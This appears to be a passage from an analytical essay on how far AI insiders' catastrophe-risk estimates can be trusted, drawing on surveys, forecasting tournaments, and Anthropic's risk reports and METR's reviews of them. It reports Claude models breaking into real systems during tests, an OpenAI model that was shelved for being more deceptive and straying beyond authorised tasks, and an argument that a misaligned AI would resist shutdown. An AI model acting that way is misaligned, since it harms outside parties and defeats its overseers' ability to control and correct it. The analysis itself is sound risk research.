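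The survey would not be good evidence of what researchers believe if worried people had been much more likely to answer it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of those it contacted took part. For the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, a rate of 4.3%, which Grace gives as 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% because they count everyone who started the survey.

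Grace's best evidence on this point is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm.

### Company researchers and academics

If closeness to AI development makes people more optimistic, researchers at companies should be less worried than academics. All three surveys allow some comparison. The third is Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, for which Severin Field surveyed 111 graduate students, researchers and engineers about their beliefs. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

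| Survey | Measure | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| | Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 12.75% | 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Most worried about hype | 7% | 4% |
| | Most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Field | "Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated" (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | 3.57 | 3.27 |
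| | Technical researchers should be concerned about such risks (same scale) | 3.71 | 3.95 |

Company researchers and academics gave the same median probability of catastrophe. Company researchers were slightly more hopeful about very good outcomes, a gap similar to the one between experts and the public. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of company researchers and academics in the UCL survey named existential risk as their greatest worry.

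Field's industry respondents were slightly more dismissive of catastrophic risk than the academics, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But the percentages he reports are consistent with a sample of only about 14 people from industry, so the difference could easily be chance. The industry respondents were also less inclined than the academics to think safety work wastes time.

In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This may be the clearest sign that industry researchers lean towards optimism, but their answers reflect their views of the public as well as of AI. Many researchers elsewhere hold a similar view. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

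Concern also fell slightly with experience. Of all the AI Impacts respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with 20 years or more in their field. Experienced respondents may have become complacent or learned to distrust dramatic predictions, or the difference may reflect their age.

None of these surveys isolates people who work for frontier companies. "Industry" covers anyone at a company who publishes research or works with machine learning, from a large AI developer to a firm that uses AI to sort parcels. Industry researchers also seem to have been less likely to respond. When Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents, industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents. The results are therefore decent evidence that working for a company doesn't by itself make AI researchers much less worried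 about catastrophe, but weak evidence about how worried the staff of frontier companies are.

O'Donovan and colleagues suggest that closeness to a technology affects how certain people are about it more than how optimistic they are. They draw on an idea from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed, and cite the wide range of researchers' worries as support. But 4,000 people can have different worries without any of them being unsure. In medicine, the surgical residents were more confident about surgical risks than the internal medicine residents, the opposite of what this idea predicts.

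### Does learning about the risk raise concern?

Field found that the people least worried about AI catastrophe also knew least about research on it. He asked respondents how familiar they were with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, like staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

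People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than the people checking them. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of the others.

Field concludes that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, an engineer's reassurance deserves less weight when the engineer has never studied how an AI system might fail. But familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. Some of this correlation may come from the few safety researchers in the sample, who were by far the most concerned and knew these ideas well. Most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship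 programme where Field ran the survey.

The causation could also run the other way. Researchers who already fear that AI might escape human control have a reason to read about instrumental convergence, while those who find the idea absurd probably won't. Grace and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own finding that respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

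The paper also reports a much larger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. This is hard to reconcile with the median of only 5% that the paper gives elsewhere for the same outcome among people who had thought more. The difference between 9% and 5% is safer to rely on.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests that concern about the risk strongly affects who chooses to attend an event about it. The audience at an event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event began, their mean estimate of the risk was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. They may already have learned a good deal about AI, but the event could not yet have influenced their answers. The paper mentions self-selection as a likely reason for the difference,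 along with the two years between the surveys and changes to the question.

Field ran a small experiment to test whether information changes people's minds. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages. One was by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, on the danger of giving machines the wrong goals, and another was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly at most, and the data were too weak to show that the passages had any effect.

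That is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern. A few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study, and only 87 people, split among four passages, reached the last part of the survey. A better test would give a full course on AI safety to a random half of a group of AI researchers and ask all of them for their estimates before and after.

Familiarity with ordinary machine learning should therefore be separated from familiarity with theories of how AI might go wrong, much as knowing the work differed from knowing the patient in the Chicago hospice study. Field's more concerned respondents knew more about these theories but slightly less about ordinary machine learning. An insider may know one subject well without knowing the other.

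### Leaders who state high figures

Several leaders of AI companies have given much higher risk estimates than the median researcher. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–25% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10–30% for Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models. It lists less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years. Estimates from academics on the list also vary, from 20% for Yoshua Bengio to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy.

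Such lists are not very reliable. This one cites Wikipedia, the campaign group PauseAI and Field's paper rather than the leaders' own statements, although its top figure for Amodei matches the 25% he gave in 2025. Numbers also change as people repeat them. Field cites Yampolskiy's and LeCun's own posts, and gives 99% for Yampolskiy and less than 1% for LeCun. The change from 99% to 99.9% cuts humanity's estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe.

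An AI company leader who states a high risk of catastrophe may still be optimistic about the company's work. The total risk depends both on how likely AI is to become extremely powerful and on how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose an academic thinks there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will ever exist, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it does. The academic's total is 5%. A company leader who puts those chances at 90% and 10% has a total of 9%. The leader states nearly twice the risk, despite being more confident that developers can make the technology safe.

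Some evidence suggests that beliefs about how far AI will go influence estimates of its danger. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, was inevitable. About 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

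In one question, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which largely removes this problem. Company researchers and academics gave the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome on that question. If staff at frontier companies also answered it, we could see whether they have unusual faith in their own safeguards or just expect more powerful systems.

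People who work on preventing catastrophe give even higher figures than most company leaders do. Fifty-nine leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey in February 2026, before a summit on the subject. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, though the correlation was weak (−0.25 between the expected year and the risk).

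That 25% isn't directly comparable with the researchers' 5%, because the question did not mention AI and so covered all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought that disempowerment had a significant chance of happening and might not make the future bad.

The selection effect is strongest among people who work to prevent an AI catastrophe, because few people make a career of preventing something they think is impossible. Some worried people also join AI companies, so selection can raise the average risk estimate inside a company as well as outside it.

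### Which way do insiders lean?

Insiders are probably more optimistic than the public about AI's benefits, since AI experts in general are. But there is no good evidence that they think catastrophe is less likely than other AI researchers do. Company researchers gave the same median estimate as academics, and two of the best-known company leaders gave figures at least twice as high. Safety specialists mostly give even higher figures, while superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave lower ones than AI experts did. An insider can therefore look optimistic or pessimistic, depending on which outsiders we compare them with.

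An estimate also isn't wrong just because it differs from other people's. If the real chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, Amodei and the median researcher have both overestimated it, Amodei by more. If it is 40%, both are too optimistic, the researcher more so. Nobody can check these estimates against the outcome yet, because the catastrophe has not happened and most of the period in which it could happen is still ahead.

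## AI forecasts and company risk reports checked by events and outside reviewers

Some people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have also made shorter-term predictions about AI, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed. Outside reviewers have examined the evidence behind one company's estimate of its own risk, and the company has since changed that estimate.

### Specialists and superforecasters

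In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. The other 89 were superforecasters, who have strong records on past forecasting questions but usually no expertise in the subject. From June to October the participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and argued with one another in teams. The institute offered money for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

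Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts on AI. In these forecasts, "catastrophe" means AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
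| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' figure for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. One possible reason is that the experts expected more powerful AI. The institute tested this in a survey after the tournament, by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median extinction risk rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If the groups had disagreed only about whether such AI was coming, the assumption should have brought them together, but the experts' figure was still six times as high. (The new question covered extinction from any cause, so the comparison is rough.)

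The groups therefore disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do. In the teams' written reasons, sceptics argued that it would be hard to kill everyone, including millions of people in remote places. Others replied that an AI might use engineered pathogens or new technology, and that it might need to succeed only once.

Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm their views, since they ran little risk of being embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

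The institute could not pay anyone in 2022 for being right about 2100, so on distant questions it rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers. The best predictors gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the AI experts in the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for the AI experts overall. This is weak support for the superforecasters, because that group was only five people and predicting what others think is a different skill from predicting what will happen. Hadshar notes that superforecasters as a group outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and that they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

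Selection may explain part of the gap. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. The effective altruism movement treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. The commenters also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

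### Predictions that have come due

By the second half of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had assigned to the AI achievements that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
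| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The experts had given the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The outcomes share a cause, since language models improved faster than most people expected in 2022, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If we treat them as a single event, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1, which is real but modest evidence.

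The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, which was twice the superforecasters' forecast and sixty times the true amount. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. If experts tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, that would explain both results.

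Across all the resolved questions, experts in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a rule of always predicting no change, because many questions were about rare events, which did not happen. The same rule would have failed badly on the AI questions.

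An earlier set of forecasts suggests that AI specialists can learn from such mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both greatly underestimated the scores at first. By the second year the researchers' calibration had improved, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Both groups could see the first year's results, so feedback alone doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the researchers understood better why they had been wrong.

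### The later panel, and what insiders predicted

None of this evidence is specific to insiders. The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer, because it regularly collects forecasts from people in the AI industry as well as from computer scientists, economists, policy experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the industry professionals' forecasts did not differ systematically from those of the other experts. That fits the surveys in which company researchers and academics gave the same median risk.

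In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete successfully 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for December was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two.

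Professional AI evaluators have also underestimated AI. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher found that their software engineering forecasts for 2026, published a month earlier, were already "much too conservative".

Insiders' own dated predictions are harder to score. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, publishes forecasts of when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. It is too early to check that forecast, and so large a change suggests that he is unsure of it. Paul Christiano's estimate of a 20% chance of severe harm within a year can be checked sooner. But a year without such harm would be only weak evidence against his estimate, which gives that outcome an 80% chance.

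### From capabilities to harm

Even if AI specialists forecast capabilities somewhat better than superforecasters do, the tournament results don't show that the specialists' higher estimates of the danger are more trustworthy. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with the same person's estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

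Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored survey forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had some experience working on or studying AI. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
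| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Will OpenAI raise its chemical, biological and nuclear risk level to "high"? | 30% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
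| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the test scores and less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They also underestimated biological risk, even though they were generally alarmed about AI. Epoch AI thinks many of them doubted that models could meaningfully help people without expertise. Even the biological risk question is only partly about harm, since OpenAI sets the risk level by what a model can do, not by counting attacks.

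For a capable model to cause harm, someone has to want to misuse it, its safeguards have to fail, and the attack has to work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts on biology or biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most thought that would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025.

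By their own reasoning, these experts should have put the risk closer to 1.5%. Their headline estimate was too low because they were wrong by at least five years about when AI would have the capability. But nobody knows whether they were right that the capability multiplies the risk by five. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they estimated that the risk would fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to trick them and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers.

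Learning which estimate is better would take a very long time. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% if the first forecaster is right and 86% if the second is, so ten such years would favour the first by only 1.13 to 1. It would take about ninety years without an epidemic to favour the first by 3 to 1. In three years, the four AI results in the tournament provided nearly that much evidence about capabilities.

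We could check forecasts of smaller disasters sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The experts' estimates of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. They gave 2% if AI advances slowly until 2030 and 10% if it advances rapidly. A forecaster who keeps underestimating AI's progress will therefore tend to underestimate the risk too, though an accurate forecast of progress doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of risk.

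### Five pages on automated research

Assessing its own models is easier for a company in one respect, because the models already exist. In February 2026 Anthropic rated three kinds of catastrophic risk besides sabotage. It rated the risk that its models would help small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", the same rating it gave sabotage. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from new kinds of weapons made by better-resourced groups "low", with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic considered both the danger its models add to that already posed by other companies' models and the danger if every developer behaved as it does. Its argument that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society relies on these ratings.

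The section on automated research covers the risk that AI could speed up science and technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that an AI with dangerous goals of its own could exploit the speedup. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all the work such research requires. The argument took five pages, compared with about 45 for sabotage.

METR accepted this verdict but, after reviewing the five pages with access to non-public material, found the evidence for it inadequate. Its main objection was to a survey in which Anthropic had asked its own staff about their use of the model. METR thought the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The surgeons who could not tell which of their own operations had gone better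 had a similar difficulty. In summarising the results, Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake that can matter in a small survey and that happened to favour the company's conclusion.

METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate research, but even if full automation is far off, the danger may be closer, because AI might speed up research a great deal before it can do all of it. If a model does 80% of the work in a laboratory and people do the rest, for example, the laboratory may already work several times faster.

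METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release. Its own tests indicated that the model could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it, but METR's tests don't depend on disclosure. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make, reached the same conclusion.

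So this estimate was probably right but badly supported. This may be common among people who know their work well. Anthropic's staff used the model every day, and they may have found its limits so obvious that they saw little need to prove them. But a reader who has only their argument can't tell whether the estimate came from familiarity with the model, a lucky guess or wishful thinking.

METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's case on sabotage, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

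### What changed in August

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. Three of the February ratings had risen.

| Risk | February | August | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions by misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Low | Cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty |
| Automated research | Very low | Low | Tests had become too easy to measure further progress |
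| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low | Filters had not been running on contractor platforms |

(rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts only two increases and describes automated research as staying at "low", but Anthropic's summary in February rated it "very low".)

The first two increases don't show that the February ratings were wrong. Anthropic had built stronger models in the meantime, including Model 2, which it uses only internally, so the risk itself may have grown. Some of the change also reflects lower confidence. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, that Anthropic's argument about misalignment led to a rating of "very low", which Anthropic then raised to "low" because it was less certain. Anthropic also said it was less confident than before about automated research,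 according to a news story carried by Webull.

The change to the weapons rating differs because it was retroactive. Anthropic had discovered that its biological-weapons filters already had a gap when it wrote the February verdict. About 133 million contractor chats went through unfiltered. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the document, although most press coverage led with misalignment.

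By Anthropic's later account, its February estimate was too low. The estimate was wrong about how well protected the models were, whether or not any contractor ever asked about a pathogen. The error may have been small, because contractors are a limited group, the staff who reviewed chats found no clearly concerning misuse, and the rating moved by one step on a scale without numbers.

Yet the February argument on weapons had looked stronger than the one on automated research. Anthropic described several layers of protection, including the filters, rewards for outsiders who found ways around them, and checks on customers who asked for exemptions. Its assessment concentrated on "universal jailbreaks", prompts that reliably defeat the filters. That focus makes sense where the filters are switched on, but they were off on the contractor platforms, so users there didn't need a jailbreak.

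METR criticized the automated research section because its reasons did not establish its conclusion. A reviewer who applied the same test to the weapons section could have approved it and missed the error, because the reasoning depended on a false assumption about where the filters were running. Finding the error required checking the systems on each platform. Reviewing a company's argument and inspecting its systems catch different mistakes. METR's reviews of the February report mainly examined the argument, and they did not cover the weapons section.

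Zvi makes a related point about misalignment. Anthropic listed eight ways a misaligned model might do serious damage, and argued that each was unlikely or that the company would notice it. Zvi objects that a company can prepare for the dangers on its list and learn little about a danger it didn't list. The objection applies to anyone who assesses a complicated system, including outside reviewers, but the missing filters are a good example of an unlisted danger. Anthropic accepts that similar gaps may exist elsewhere, according to the Webull story.

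### Tests that were not isolated

Anthropic was also mistaken about some of its cybersecurity tests. Between July and September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). According to Zvi, the company found the first incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This matters for the risk estimates because Anthropic's case on misalignment depends partly on noticing when a model misbehaves.

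### A release that OpenAI called off

So far the company's errors have made its models look safer than they were. By contrast, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety work there, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

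Here insiders tested their own product, reached an unwelcome conclusion and acted on it, presumably at a high cost. That is hard to explain if money or attachment always biases a company's judgement towards reassurance. But it doesn't show that OpenAI's standard is strict enough, because we can't tell from one model's failure how many dangerous models would pass the tests. Similarly, surgeons who decline to join a piece of bowel show that they sometimes expect trouble, but not that they are right about the joins they do make.

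Outsiders can also be too cynical about developers' risk reports. In 2025 OpenAI raised its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for models acting autonomously. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters underestimated the chance that the weapons rating would rise partly because they overestimated OpenAI's incentive to downplay such risks.

A developer may withhold a model for reasons other than caution. Axios reported that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its best public model at the time. Model 2 may be too dangerous to release, but Zvi points out that it may instead be specialised for internal work, or Anthropic may not want to help its competitors go faster. OpenAI's decision is better evidence of caution because the company had planned a release and gave a failed safety test as the reason for cancelling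 it.

### Companies that publish their mistakes

Nearly all the errors described here are Anthropic's, and most are public because Anthropic disclosed them. Its August report is 186 pages long. A company that published only ten reassuring pages would give reviewers much less to criticize, and one that never searched its old test records would not find any break-ins. Ranking companies by how few mistakes they admit would therefore tend to put the most honest and diligent ones last. Hospital comparisons have the same problem, because a hospital that records every minor infection appears to have the most infections.

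Zvi, who disputes many of Anthropic's arguments, thought somewhat better of the company after reading the August report. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. His response is reasonable given those expectations, but a reader who had accepted the February ratings should have thought less of the company after learning about the missing filters.

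Anthropic still chooses what to disclose and who may check it. A trust that helps govern the company can request an outside review of the August report, but Zvi noted at the time that it had not done so. Greg Casar (2026), a US congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive in September to complain about the company's answers to his questions on the cybersecurity incidents. The company had not released the logs he had asked for or told him how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its limits. That count would be the best indication of how common such failures are.

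## How far the medical findings apply to AI companies

Hospitals routinely keep the kind of count that Casar asked Anthropic for. Researchers could show that surgeons overestimate deaths and underestimate leaks only because someone had counted both. AI companies differ from hospitals in this and several other ways, and some of these differences are reasons to trust AI insiders' estimates more than doctors'.

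### No catastrophes to learn from

Heart surgeons learn within weeks whether each patient survived, yet they still misjudge the level of risk. AI developers have never seen the kind of catastrophe whose risk they are estimating, so Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for sound intuition, regular clues and enough chances to learn them, don't hold. That weakens the case for trusting anyone's intuition about catastrophe, including an insider's.

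Developers may not get a second attempt either, whereas a hospital that loses a patient can change its procedure before treating the next one. Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that once an AI with the wrong goals controls important decisions, it will not let people switch it off or reprogram it.

Developers do see smaller failures, such as models that break into outside systems during tests. If they see enough of them, they could become good at estimating how often a safeguard fails. That would help them estimate the risk of catastrophe only if catastrophes would begin in the same way as these smaller failures.

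A surgeon with no feeling for a patient's chances can at least start from the usual death rate for the operation. For AI catastrophe there is no such base rate, and Growiec and Prettner see "no historical precedents or even close analogies" to draw on. They break the problem into four probabilities:

- p₁, that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives;
- p₂, that such AI takes over the most important decisions;
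- p₃, that its goals then conflict with human welfare;
- p₄, that its goals start out right but it can't correct them when they later go wrong.

The chance of catastrophe is p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄). Someone who has no idea and answers 50% for each probability gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner also made up values to fit Dario Amodei's public estimates (100%, 30%, 30% and 50%), which give about 20%. A figure near 20% could therefore come from detailed knowledge or from none. Separate estimates of the four probabilities would be more informative, but Growiec and Prettner know of no study that has asked experts for them. Insiders have no base rate to work from, which is a reason to defer to them less, but superforecasters don't have one either.

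### Who bears the harm

If an AI developer caused human extinction, its own staff would die too, whereas a surgeon survives a failed operation. That gives the staff a reason to be careful. But most of the people at risk don't work for an AI company or own shares in one, and unlike surgical patients, they haven't been asked for their consent.

This difference has more to do with whether a risk is acceptable than with how large it is. A verdict such as "low" can mean either improbable or tolerable, and experts disagree about which risks are tolerable. In Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 39% of British toxicologists agreed that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent. A reader could therefore accept an insider's estimate of a risk's probability and still reject the insider's conclusion that the risk is acceptable. Chakravorti (2026),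 in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's share prospectus covers the dangers to investors at length and those to everyone else only briefly.

### New models and private tests

Most operations change slowly, so what a surgeon learned ten years ago is still useful. AI companies replace their models within months, which makes long experience less useful than it is in surgery and recent access more useful. Risk estimates also go out of date sooner, perhaps before outsiders have finished reviewing them.

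Early access to new models is the best reason to listen to insiders. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the big companies work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. An insider who warns that the next model will be much better at hacking may already have seen it hack something. Surgeons also know things that a risk score leaves out, and adding their judgment to the score usually made predictions slightly more accurate.

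AI companies' private information is mostly about what their models can do, though, and in the forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on the early questions had almost no relation to how worried they were about the long run. Outsiders can also usually use a secret model within months, so private information can't explain disagreements about the danger that have lasted for years.

### Who joins and who leaves

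Doctors may choose a specialty because they believe in its treatments. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues similarly that people who expect rapid AI progress are more likely to enter the field. In a collection of past predictions, the median person working on artificial general intelligence expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI Impacts thinks selection could explain as much as the whole gap, but concedes that expertise might explain it instead.

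This optimism is about how soon powerful AI will arrive, not how safe it will be. People who expect it soon often give a higher chance of catastrophe, so this kind of selection could make insiders more alarmed. It is also no longer obvious that the early dates were too early, since AI has recently advanced faster than most specialists forecast.

Some people also enter the field because they fear AI might kill everyone, a motive with no real equivalent in medicine. Many of those who are worried about AI stay at the companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes an open letter from July 2026 that urged the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who work at frontier companies signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter doesn't show what share of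 staff are worried, or how likely the signers think a catastrophe is.

Others leave their companies. Before Coxon, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. If 30 of a company's 100 employees put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other 70 put it at 2%, the average estimate is 7.4%. If ten of the more worried employees then resign, the average falls to 6%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

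We can't tell from the famous cases whether departures leave a company's remaining staff less worried overall, because an engineer who leaves after finding the fears silly doesn't make the news. Publicity is also a poor guide to credibility. Coxon's post drew over 100 million views, while Leike's nearly identical post drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to the public having turned against data centres between the two posts.

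Hinton resigned so that he could speak freely, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. That is close to what Hubinger and Amodei say while still employed, which is slight evidence against the idea that staff hide much higher estimates until they leave. (Growiec and Prettner list Hinton at about 50%, so even this comparison depends on which source one uses.)

Medicine mostly attracts people who believe in its treatments, but AI attracts both enthusiasts and people worried about the technology, so we can't infer from the medical evidence whether this selection raises or lowers an AI company's risk estimates.

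### Does reassurance pay, or does alarm?

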